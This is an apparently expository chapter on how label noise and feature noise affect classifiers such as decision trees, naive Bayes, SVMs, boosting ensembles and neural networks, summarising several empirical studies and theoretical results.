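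### Conflicting accounts of Zhu and Wu's study

Researchers often cite a 2004 study by Zhu and Wu for the claim that label noise does more harm than feature noise. According to Nettleton and colleagues, Zhu and Wu tested both kinds of noise in the training data, in the test data, and in both together. They worked mainly with C4.5 and made some comparisons with HCV, 1R and Prism, which learn if-then rules.

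Other papers report several of their findings. Hasan and Chu's *Noise in Datasets* (2022) reports that accuracy fell linearly as feature noise increased, and that removing examples with wrong labels was likely to improve accuracy. SCI2S adds that feature noise did more harm in features that were highly correlated with the class. This fits Quinlan's results, in which one wrong value in the most sensitive feature did about four times as much harm as an average wrong value.

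Mannino and colleagues report that Zhu and Wu also recommended clean training data, no matter how noisy the field data are. This conflicts with Quinlan's advice, but probably only when features are very noisy. A hospital whose readings are wrong 5% of the time has little reason to leave errors in its training records, because the readings still contain most of their information.

Accounts of what Zhu and Wu found contradict each other. Frénay and Verleysen's survey cites them as showing that label noise is potentially more harmful. Sáez Muñoz (2014), in *Estudios para clasificación con datos con ruido*, a doctoral thesis from Granada, also cites them as showing that label noise is more disruptive. But the SCI2S overview, from the same research group as the thesis, cites them as showing that feature noise is more harmful. The overview is probably mistaken, since the survey and the thesis agree.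 Such a disagreement can easily arise because the same data can support both statements, as Quinlan's table shows.

Sáez Muñoz adds that feature noise is more common than label noise. If so, feature noise could do more harm in total, even though a wrong label does more harm than a wrong feature value.

### A comparison of five classifiers

Hasan and Chu's more recent study covers more kinds of classifier. They used ten small data sets, of 150 to 2,310 examples each, and five classifiers: a C4.5 tree, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class), a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest. They changed 10% to 50% of the training labels to a different class. In separate tests, they added Gaussian errors with a variance of 0.5 or 0.7 to the training features.

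The table shows average scores across the ten data sets. The score is the AUC for eight of them. For the other two, whose classes differ greatly in size, it is the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a classifier finds the examples of one class.

| Classifier | 10% label noise | 20% label noise | 50% label noise | Feature noise, variance 0.5 | Feature noise, variance 0.7 |
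|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| C4.5 tree | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In Hasan and Chu's experiment, either amount of feature noise did more harm to all five classifiers than 10% label noise and less harm than 20% label noise. Their conclusion that label noise is more dangerous depends on their having included levels of up to 50%, at which the labels in the three two-class data sets contain no information. If they had stopped at 10%, the same experiment would have shown feature noise to be worse.

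A variance of 0.5 also has no natural equivalent as a percentage of wrong labels. The effect of noise with that variance depends on the scale of the feature, and Hasan and Chu do not mention rescaling the features. In Iris, petal widths range from 0.1 to 2.5 centimetres, so a typical error of 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) would hide much of the difference between the species. In Wine, another of the data sets, one chemical measurement ranges from under 300 to over 1,600, so the same error would be negligible. Wine was one of three data sets on which naive Bayes and the random forest did not get worse with feature noise.

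The five classifiers rank in the same order by score under both kinds of noise, but this order doesn't show how well each one tolerates noise. As label noise rose from 10% to 50%, the random forest lost 0.30 points and the nearest-neighbour classifier lost 0.25. The random forest lost more because it started higher and all the classifiers scored close to chance at 50%.

Hasan and Chu also trained neural networks on three large image datasets with Gaussian noise in the pixels. Performance fell at both low and high noise variances. They did not add label noise to these images, so these results cannot be used to compare the two kinds of noise.

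### Why redundancy among features matters

Frénay and Verleysen's first reason holds only if the features contain overlapping information, because otherwise intact features can't make up for a wrong one. The next table compares two extreme cases in which 10% of each feature's values are wrong when the classifier is in use. In the redundant case, each feature would reveal the class by itself if it were accurate, so the best rule is a majority vote. In the parity case, the class depends on whether the number of "yes" values is odd or even, and all combinations are equally common. The figures are the lowest errors any classifier could achieve.

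| Number of features | Redundant features | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 33.6% |

As the number of features grows, feature noise lowers accuracy less in the redundant case and more in the parity case. Symmetric label noise at the same rate would not lower accuracy in either case, given enough training data and a learner that could find the right rule.

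Most real data sets, including Quinlan's chess data, lie somewhere between these extremes. In a separate test of missing values, Quinlan deleted a value of one of the three most important features and used a decision tree to predict it from the class and the other features. The predictions for the three features were wrong 19%, 22% and 19% of the time, compared with 28%, 27% and 40% for always guessing the most common value, so the other features contained some, but not all, of the missing information. This fits the main experiment, where turning the most sensitive feature into pure noise raised the error to 10.8%, far below the 26% from ignoring all the features.

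### When each claim holds

The evidence that label noise does more harm is strongest when comparing one wrong label with one wrong feature value. In Quinlan's data, noise in the label lowered accuracy more than noise in even the most sensitive feature. A hospital that can recheck only one entry per patient should therefore usually recheck the diagnosis. If it can recheck more, it should next check the features most closely related to the diagnosis.

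Label noise is also likely to do more harm than feature noise when the feature errors are few or affect redundant measurements. The same is true when the label errors fall mainly on one class, because they shift the decision threshold and more data cannot correct the shift. Even random label errors do a lot of harm when the training set is small or the leaves of a decision tree contain few examples.

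Feature noise tends to do more harm than label noise when every field has the same error rate, when there are many features, and when the class depends on several of them together. If the features still contain errors when the classifier is used, more training data cannot make up for them, so feature noise becomes more harmful relative to label noise as the training set grows, provided that the label errors are symmetric.

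The choice of classifier also affects which kind of noise does more harm, and much of the evidence for the usual view comes from decision trees. Some newer models are less affected by random label errors. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, takes the labelled examples of a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested it on two-class data with two informative features, and its AUC did not fall even with 35% of the labels flipped. This is a favourable test, because symmetric noise leaves the ranking of the class probabilities intact and AUC measures only ranking.

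*TabICLv2* (2026) describes a similar model and compares it with tree-based methods on six real two-class data sets, chosen because they seemed to contain little noise. The researchers replaced up to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which makes up to about 25% of the labels wrong if both classes are equally likely to be drawn. The new model's performance tended to fall less than the tree-based methods' did. Random label errors may therefore harm such models less than they harmed Quinlan's trees.

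## How nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, support vector machines and ensembles differ

A wrong label harms each kind of classifier at a different step. A nearest-neighbour classifier counts it as a vote, naive Bayes adds it to a total, and a support vector machine treats it as a margin violation. Some ensembles, which combine many classifiers, give it more weight in each training round. These differences explain many of the experimental results, though settings such as the number of neighbours can matter as much as the choice of method.

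### Nearest neighbours: the vote

To classify a new patient, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training patients with the most similar features and predicts their most common label. With k = 1, it copies the nearest patient's label, even if that label is wrong. Random flips don't change which patient is nearest, so the earlier formula for disagreement with noisy labels also gives the error for k = 1. With two classes, an error of 10% with clean training labels rises to 26% at η = 0.2, and more data cannot bring it below 20%.

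With a larger k, correct labels can outvote wrong ones, as they do in a large leaf of a decision tree. The error rates given earlier for votes in leaves apply more directly to neighbours, because a nearest-neighbour classifier picks neighbours without using their labels. But a larger k also gives less similar patients a vote. If the training set contains only three patients with an unusual form of pneumonia, they can never outvote four healthy neighbours when k = 7.

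Feature noise changes the distances that nearest neighbours uses to compare examples. Suppose two similar patients differ by 0.1 on each of ten features, all scaled from 0 to 1. Their squared distance is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. If an error makes them differ by 0.5 on one feature, the squared distance rises to 0.34, and the two may no longer be neighbours even though the other nine features still match. One remedy is to give unreliable features less weight in the distance. Sáez Muñoz calculated such weights with statistical tests and found that they reduced the harm from feature noise.

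### Naive Bayes: the totals

Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies the evidence from all the features as if they were independent. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a fever. A fever then multiplies the odds of illness by 8. Mislabelling one patient changes each percentage by less than 0.2 points.

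A fever is weaker evidence of illness when many labels are wrong. At η = 0.2, the patients recorded as ill consist of 400 ill and 100 healthy people. In this group 66% have a fever, compared with 24% of those recorded as healthy. A fever still points towards illness, but it now multiplies the odds by only 2.75.

Noise can change a prediction when features support different classes, because it weakens strong evidence more than weak evidence. Suppose a test is positive for 99% of ill people and 1% of healthy people, and each of five minor signs occurs in 30% of ill people and 60% of healthy people. The table shows the calculation for a patient with a positive test and all five signs, assuming half of all patients are ill.

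| Evidence | Factor with clean labels | Factor at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 99 | 3.85 |
| Each minor sign | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All six together | 3.1 | 0.51 |
| Estimated probability of illness | 76% | 34% |

More data would not correct this error. Each recorded class now mixes ill and healthy people, so the features are no longer independent within it, which violates the main assumption of naive Bayes. The method is therefore not noise-tolerant in the strict sense, even when that assumption holds for the true classes. The harm is small in this example, because the noise changes the prediction for fewer than 1% of patients.

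### Support vector machines: the margin

A linear support vector machine gives each patient a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and predicts the class from its sign. With labels y of +1 and −1, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × score)

where w is the list of feature weights. The terms in the sum are the hinge loss, which penalises examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The setting C controls how heavily these violations count against the preference for a wide margin.

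In a support vector machine, a correctly labelled positive example with a score of 3 has zero hinge loss, and removing it would leave the boundary unchanged. If its label is flipped, its loss at the same score is 4. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples that touch or violate the margin. Every mislabelled example that the machine assigns to its true class violates the margin, so it is a support vector.

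The weight of a support vector can't exceed C, but the vector's effect on the boundary also depends on its feature values, so mislabelled patients with extreme measurements do the most harm. Random label flips mostly shrink w and leave the boundary where it was if both classes are equally large and similarly spread, but they can move the boundary if one class is larger or more spread out.

### Four classifiers on the same noisy data

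Nettleton and colleagues compared naive Bayes, C4.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 and a linear support vector machine. They expected naive Bayes and C4.5 to cope better with noise, because the other two rely on individual examples. They split each three-class problem into three problems of one class against the rest, so their 13 two-class data sets came from only seven sources.

They report ordinary accuracy and the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes. If 90% of examples belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 90% accuracy but a geometric mean of zero. Each cell shows the average accuracy, followed by the average geometric mean.

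| Noise | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | Nearest neighbour | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.1 / 77.9 | 89.3 / 80.2 | 90.8 / 82.0 | 87.2 / 60.6 |
| 50% feature noise in training | 88.1 / 71.7 | 86.3 / 64.7 | 82.3 / 69.5 | 84.8 / 47.0 |
| 50% feature noise in testing | 73.7 / 52.7 | 73.7 / 61.4 | 74.3 / 58.5 | 77.3 / 45.1 |
| 50% feature noise in both | 77.1 / 53.1 | 75.7 / 46.9 | 72.6 / 53.1 | 77.0 / 32.9 |
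| 10% label noise in training | 86.9 / 76.3 | 89.1 / 80.2 | 86.2 / 79.2 | 86.6 / 65.8 |
| 50% label noise in training | 68.2 / 67.6 | 54.0 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 63.8 | 39.4 / 17.4 |

Nettleton and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes was the most robust and the support vector machine the least. The first conclusion has reasonable support. Feature noise in training lowered naive Bayes's accuracy by only 2.0 points. The nearest-neighbour classifier lost 8.5 points, probably because errors in any feature distort the distances it computes between examples.

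The evidence that the support vector machine is sensitive to noise is weaker. Without added noise, its geometric mean was about 20 points below those of the other classifiers, and on three data sets it was zero. Feature noise in the training data lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, less than it lowered C4.5's. Its geometric mean rose with 10% label noise.

That rise occurs because the experiment, unusually, flips labels only from the larger class to the smaller one, which counteracts a classifier's tendency to predict the larger class too often. At a noise level of 50%, each example in the larger class has an even chance of being mislabelled, while the smaller class keeps all its labels. In a data set made from Iris, 100 of the 150 flowers belong to the larger class, but only about 50 still have its label after the flips. The threshold shifts so far that a learner can minimise disagreements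 with the labels by never predicting the larger class.

This helps explain the support vector machine's 39.4% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing. Always predicting the smaller class would give an average accuracy of 30.1% on these data sets, so the support vector machine probably predicted that class nearly every time. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies training labels, which are right about half the time for the larger class and mostly right for the smaller one. It could reach about 65% accuracy if the classes never overlapped, and it reached 60.5%.

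Naive Bayes has an advantage under this kind of noise. The examples that keep the larger class's label are a fair sample of that class, so the bell curves fitted to them stay about right. The smaller class's curves are fitted to examples from both classes, which makes them wide and low. The larger class's curve is therefore usually still higher at values typical of that class.

With 10% label noise, the four classifiers did not differ by a statistically significant amount on either measure. At 50%, feature noise in testing alone did more harm on average than feature noise in training alone, on both measures, which conflicts with the paper's statement that noise in the training data causes the most difficulty.

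The methods rank differently in other experiments. In Hasan and Chu's comparison, naive Bayes also scored above C4.5 and nearest neighbours, but so did the support vector machine.

### Bagging averages and AdaBoost reweights

Bagging and AdaBoost both train many classifiers, usually decision trees, and combine their votes, but they treat difficult examples in opposite ways.

Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. A sample the same size as the training set leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, so a given wrong label affects only about 63% of the trees. Those trees may form differently shaped exceptions around it, so the overall vote can still give new patients nearby the right diagnosis. Bagging helps here only because trees change a lot from sample to sample. It doesn't help a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, because a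 patient's nearest neighbour appears in about 63% of the samples and so its label always wins the vote.

AdaBoost trains its trees in sequence and makes each one concentrate on the examples that the previous one got wrong. After each round, the weight of a misclassified example grows relative to that of a correctly classified one by a factor of

(1 − weighted error) / weighted error

If a tree's weighted error is 0.2, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the tree misclassifies by 4, relative to the examples it classifies correctly. After three such trees, the weight of an example that all three misclassify has grown 64-fold relative to one that all three classify correctly. This extra weight is useful if the example is difficult but correctly labelled. If the label is wrong, a good tree should predict a different one, so AdaBoost keeps raising the example's weight until some tree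 predicts the wrong label.

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) tested bagging with 200 C4.5 trees and AdaBoost with up to 100. On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 and never significantly less accurate. It beat bagging on eight and lost to it on one.

Dietterich then mislabelled a fixed share of the examples in nine of the data sets. The table counts significant wins, losses and ties for the first method in each pair.

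| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | Bagging against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 0–5–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 5–1–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 6–0–3 |

Even 5% noise reversed the ranking of bagging and AdaBoost. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets.

To test the explanation, Dietterich tracked the weights on a set of thyroid records called Sick, in which 560 of 2,800 training labels (20%) were wrong. The examples with wrong labels soon held about half the total weight, so each had on average four times the weight of a correctly labelled one. This matches the formula, which multiplies the weight of the mislabelled 20% by 4 if a tree misclassifies exactly those examples, making their total weight equal to that of the other 80%. Many later trees had error rates close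 to 45%, little better than guessing.

A third method, which picked each split at random from the 20 best candidates, did about as well as bagging on clean data. With noise, it never beat bagging on more than one data set. Dietterich suggests, but did not test, that this is because every randomised tree is trained on all the mislabelled examples, while bagging leaves some of them out of each tree's training data.

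The exact counts may not be reliable. Dietterich warns that the statistical test used for most of the data sets finds too many differences. He also chose the nine data sets because at least one pair of ensemble methods had already differed on them. The test labels were noisy too, which makes real differences look smaller but doesn't favour either method.

### Which loss functions tolerate random flips

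AdaBoost's response to noise also follows from its loss function, exp(−margin), where the margin is the label times the combined score. An example with a margin of −3 gets about 20 times the weight of one on the boundary. LogitBoost, a related method, uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−margin)), which gives the same example less than twice the weight of one on the boundary. LogitBoost is therefore less sensitive to wrong labels, but it is not noise-tolerant.

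In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) worked out which losses tolerate label noise. The 0–1 loss, which counts errors, tolerates symmetric noise. It also tolerates instance-dependent noise if every example's label has a less than one-half chance of being flipped and some classifier under consideration is perfect on clean labels. Squared error tolerates symmetric noise for linear classifiers, because flipping labels with probability η < 1/2 multiplies all the fitted weights and the constant by 1 − 2η, which leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged.

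For the hinge, exponential and logistic losses, Manwani and Sastry use a counterexample with three points on a line. The points at 5 and 10 are negative and the one at 11 is positive, so any threshold between 10 and 11 is correct. The table shows the thresholds learned from unlimited noisy copies of these points at η = 0.3. The squared-error row applies the same calculation to ordinary linear regression.

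| Loss | Threshold, clean labels | Threshold, η = 0.3 | Point at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.5 | 8.3 | wrong |
| Logistic | 10.5 | 9.9 | wrong |
| Hinge | 10.4 | 8.0 | wrong |
| Squared error | 10.1 | 10.1 | right |

The point at 5 causes the problem. Flipping its label to positive puts it far on the wrong side of the threshold, and the easiest way to reduce its penalty is to move the threshold towards it. No positive point lies equally far away on the other side to offset its effect.

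Manwani and Sastry also trained linear classifiers to separate one species in Iris from the other two. They flipped labels ten times at each noise rate and measured accuracy against the original labels of the same flowers.

| Symmetric noise | Counting errors | Hinge | Squared error | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 97.1% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
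| 30% | 97.1% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

Squared error lost little accuracy under noise, but it started six points lower. Even at 30% noise it only equalled logistic regression, which is not noise-tolerant. The hinge loss did worst, but the researchers set C to 1,000, which penalises violations very heavily, so a smaller C might have done better. Minimising the number of errors directly gave the best results under noise, but it is computationally hard, and the algorithm they used works only for linear classifiers.

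### Four examples that defeat convex boosting

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a better choice of loss can't rule out counterexamples like these within a large family of boosting methods. The family includes AdaBoost, LogitBoost and any other method that adds up weighted base classifiers to minimise a loss that is smooth and convex, never rises as the margin grows, and falls towards zero.

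For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and one half, Long and Servedio construct a data set of four examples. The method learns to classify all four correctly without noise but misclassifies two of them with noise, even if it has the exact noisy distribution, so the errors aren't due to a small sample.

All four examples are truly positive, and two of them are identical. The method combines two base classifiers, h₁ and h₂, which output numbers between −1 and 1. The correct rule uses only h₁, which is positive for every example. The construction includes a small distance chosen to suit the loss and noise rate. A distance of 0.05 works for AdaBoost's exponential loss at η = 0.2, and minimising the loss then gives h₁ a weight of 0.79 and h₂ a weight of 1.38.

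| Example | Copies | h₁ | h₂ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Puller | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Penalizer | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

On clean labels, the method can raise the weight of h₁ without limit, which gives every example a high score. With noisy labels, giving the penalizers a score of 1 through h₁ alone would require a weight of 20, and each flipped copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of exp(20), or about 485 million. The weight of h₁ therefore stays below 1.

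This leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero. Adding weight to h₂ then lowers the total loss, because each unit raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penalizer's by only 0.05. The method keeps adding weight until the penalizers are misclassified.

Stopping early doesn't help, because a rotated version of the data makes the method reach the bad solution in its first round. Limiting the total weight doesn't help either if the limit is fixed before the data is given, because a similar construction can then push the error as close to one half as desired.

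Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with 21 yes/no features and 10% label noise. A majority vote over all the features would have had a training error of at most about 10%, but AdaBoost averaged 33%, LogitBoost 30%, and MadaBoost, a variant whose loss grows more slowly, 27%. In *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), Freund explains that LogitBoost fails on this problem because it gives large weights to mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers but only a small weight to each penalizer.

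### What the theorem leaves open

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes several later papers that cite the theorem as proof that convex losses in general cannot cope with random label noise. Squared error is convex, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the loss rises again for large positive margins.

The theorem also depends on the kind of classifier being trained. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear combination of base classifiers rather than to the loss or the algorithm. The four examples illustrate why. A small tree that separates the three kinds of example can give each kind its own score. Under exponential loss at η = 0.2, the best score for each is

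½ ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.69

which is positive, so all four predictions are correct.

Boosted decision trees can usually form such separate groups, so the theorem does not imply that they will collapse. But with limited data, the same flexibility lets them isolate individual wrong labels. AdaBoost's poor results in Dietterich's experiments are probably due more to this overfitting than to Long and Servedio's construction.

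Long and Servedio list further exceptions. Some boosting methods group the examples with a branching program instead of adding up votes, and provably tolerate symmetric noise at any rate below one half. Others, such as BrownBoost, use a non-convex loss that levels off for examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which limits the influence of a wrong label. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental evidence that BrownBoost can overcome random label flips. The theorem also leaves open whether convex methods can tolerate low noise rates that depend on how clearly the base classifiers separate the classes.

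### Boosting against the worst case

A classifier trained with a noise-tolerant loss can still be inaccurate. The unhinged loss, 1 − margin, is convex and tolerates symmetric noise because flipping labels with probability η multiplies the expected average margin by 1 − 2η. But a few examples with very large margins can dominate that average. Suppose two positive examples have features (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The rule "first feature plus twice the second" classifies both correctly, with scores of 4 and 1. Maximising the average margin with a weight vector of fixed length points the weights towards the examples' average, (1.5, 0.5). Using that average as the weights gives the second example a score of −1, so it is misclassified.

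Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, avoid this by putting a limit on every score. Their method, RMBoost, considers every possible distribution of examples that roughly matches the training data, as measured by the average agreement between each base classifier and the labels. It then finds the rule with the lowest error in the worst of these cases. They prove that this is the same as minimising

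1/2 − average margin + λ × total weight

while keeping every score between −1/2 and 1/2. The λ term penalises large weights, and their default is λ = 1/√n for n examples. Because of the limit on scores, flipping one label can change that example's contribution to the average by at most 1, whereas under exponential loss there is no upper limit.

Their guarantee covers any pattern of label noise and a finite training set. It compares RMBoost's error with that of an ideal version trained on unlimited clean data. Besides a term for imperfect optimisation, the bound on the gap is proportional to

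(sampling error + 2 × standard deviation of the noise rate + λ) / (1 − 2η)

where the standard deviation measures how much the chance of a label error varies between examples. For symmetric noise it is zero, and the remaining terms shrink as the data grow, so RMBoost is noise-tolerant in that case. For instance-dependent noise, the bound does not shrink to zero.

Mazuelas and Álvarez tested the method on eight two-class data sets. The table averages their rounded error rates.

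| Method | Error, no noise added | Error, 10% symmetric noise | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 3.9 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 |
| XGBoost with squared error | 21.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 |

Noise raised the error of XGBoost with squared error as little as it raised RMBoost's, but XGBoost had the highest error of the four on the original labels. RMBoost did not do best on every data set. On QSAR, a set of chemical compounds, its error rose from 15% to 20%, while LogitBoost's rose from 14% to 18%. RMBoost also becomes slow on large training sets. AdaBoost's increase of 3.9 points is more typical than the 50% error in Long and Servedio's theorem, which depends on a data set constructed to make the method fail.

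### Gradient-boosted trees in recent tests

Most current boosting programs, including XGBoost, use gradient boosting. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, compared three versions of gradient boosting with other classifiers on 8,054 malicious programs from seven families. They randomly flipped 10% to 100% of the training labels in each family. This is symmetric noise, although they describe it as an adversarial attack.

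On clean labels, a random forest and all three boosting programs were about 98% accurate or better, and a support vector machine about 96%. With noise, the ranking changed:

| Classifier | Effect of flipping more labels |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | almost none up to 60%, a slight loss at 70%, then a steep fall |
| Ordinary gradient boosting | small losses, comparable to the most robust models |
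| XGBoost and LightGBM | much larger losses |
| Random forest | a nearly steady decline from the start, the worst result overall |

The support vector machine's result is almost the reverse of its result in Nettleton and colleagues' experiment, and the kind of noise probably explains much of the difference. If the errors are spread evenly over seven families, the correct label stays the most common one within each family until 86% of its labels are wrong. If labels are flipped in one direction between two classes, the correct label stops being the most common in the mislabelled class once 50% are wrong.

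Accuracy could fall somewhat before noise reaches 86% because the families differ in size. At 80% noise, about 580 programs from the largest family would be mislabelled as each smaller family, more than the 427 programs in the second largest family that would still have the correct label.

The random forest's decline also contrasts with the results of Ghosh and colleagues, whose forests lost little accuracy at 20% noise. Tree size may explain the difference, since Ghosh and colleagues required at least 50 examples in each leaf, while standard forest programs let trees grow until their leaves are pure. It may also explain why XGBoost and LightGBM did worse than ordinary gradient boosting, since their default settings allow larger trees. The comparison used only one data set, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the three programs.

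*ITBoost* reports better results under label noise than XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and TabPFN on five data sets, and the best average performance on clean data. At each boosting round, the method records whether an example's remaining error is positive or negative. It then measures how irregular the resulting sequence is by how poorly it compresses. Examples with the most irregular sequences keep only 37% of the weight they would otherwise have.

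This measure doesn't work with every loss. Under logistic loss, which the paper uses in its theoretical analysis, the remaining error always has the same sign as the recorded label, so every sequence is constant and has the same complexity. The sign can change under squared error because a score can overshoot its target. The paper also excludes systematic mistakes, which produce steady errors much like those of hard but correctly labelled examples.

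## How neural networks respond to noisy labels

A neural network passes an example's features through layers of adjustable weights and produces a probability for each class. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a batch of examples. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Large networks can eventually reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. They usually first learn what the examples of a class have in common, so the damage from noise depends on when training stops as well as on network size and the amount of data.

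### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained several networks on the relabelled images. Nothing in an image predicts such a label, so a network can match the labels only by memorising them. The table shows networks trained without regularisation.

| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
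|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels matched 95% of them. Training took only a small multiple of the usual time, and the researchers did not have to adjust any settings.

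Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any labels for n examples with d features. The first d weights combine the features into a single number that differs for every example. Each of the n hidden units responds only to numbers above its threshold, which is set just below one example's number. If the units are added from the lowest threshold to the highest, each one can correct the output for its own example without changing the outputs for examples with lower numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so about 103,000 weights are enough, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

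Error bounds based on the VC dimension are therefore uninformative for such networks, because the networks can match any labelling of the sample. Regularisation does not explain their success either. The small Inception reached 85.8% accuracy on true labels without random cropping or a penalty on large weights, and 89.1% with both. On ImageNet, the larger network still matched about 90% of the random labels with its regularisers switched on.

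### Why memorising does not ruin a network

A classifier can memorise every training label and still predict well. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 memorises all its training labels, but a wrong label affects only predictions for new examples that are closest to the mislabelled one. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted the whole training set. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only when all the labels were random.

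When Jiang and colleagues flipped 20%, 40% and 80% of the labels in Mini-ImageNet, their network's final accuracy was close to its accuracy with clean labels multiplied by the share of labels that were still correct. At 40% noise, for example, this product is 43.7% and the measured accuracy was 43.5%. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training image would lose accuracy in the same proportion. The pattern does not hold for every dataset, since accuracy fell much faster on Stanford Cars.

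### Shared patterns first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks also memorise real data one example at a time. They trained a network on real images for one epoch from each of 100 different starting points. The network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, which suggests that the easy images fit patterns the network learns quickly. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance.

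They then replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks matched most of the training labels, then fell as they fit the rest. While accuracy was falling, tiny changes to an image altered the predicted class more often. The networks were probably assigning the wrong class to small regions around mislabelled images, as an oversized decision tree does.

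A simplified calculation shows why learning happens in this order. Suppose 100 similar X-rays all show pneumonia, but 20 of them have the wrong label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If the network gives all 100 images a probability p of pneumonia, each correct label pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p and each wrong label pushes it down with a strength of p. The total effect on any feature that all the images share is

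net push = 80(1 − p) − 20p

At the start, p is 0.5 and the net push on the shared features is 30, whereas a detail found in only one mislabelled image gets a push of 0.5. The network therefore learns the shared features much faster. At p = 0.8 the net push is zero, and the network diagnoses all 100 patients correctly, although its diagnoses differ from 20 of the labels. From then on, it can lower its loss only by using details of individual images. Each wrong label now pushes with strength 0.8 and each correct one with strength 0.2, so with further training the network mostly memorises the wrong labels.

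*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) followed this process in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, counting how many mislabelled training images the network assigned to their true class, to the wrong recorded class or to some other class. Gradually replacing the labels with running averages of the network's own predictions was not enough to prevent memorization, because the averages eventually fitted the wrong labels too. The researchers prevented this by adding a penalty that kept the network close to what it had learned early on.

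### When early stopping works and when it fails

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, can prevent a large loss of accuracy. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) normally trained their networks for 10 epochs, about when overfitting began on clean data. When they continued to 100 epochs with noisy labels, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch peaked and then fell sharply.

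The held-out labels usually come from the same source as the training labels and contain the same kinds of mistakes. Under symmetric noise, these mistakes do little harm if there are enough held-out labels, but Toner and Storkey's proof implies that other kinds of noise can make accuracy measured on those labels peak at the wrong epoch.

Early stopping also depends on wrong labels being harder to learn than right ones. If 60 of the 100 X-rays had the same wrong label, their shared features would push the network towards the wrong class from the first step, and no stopping point would help. The network can also learn a systematic error early when it affects only a minority of a class, because the wrong labels can form a pattern. Human labelling mistakes are often systematic, as CIFAR-10's human labels showed.

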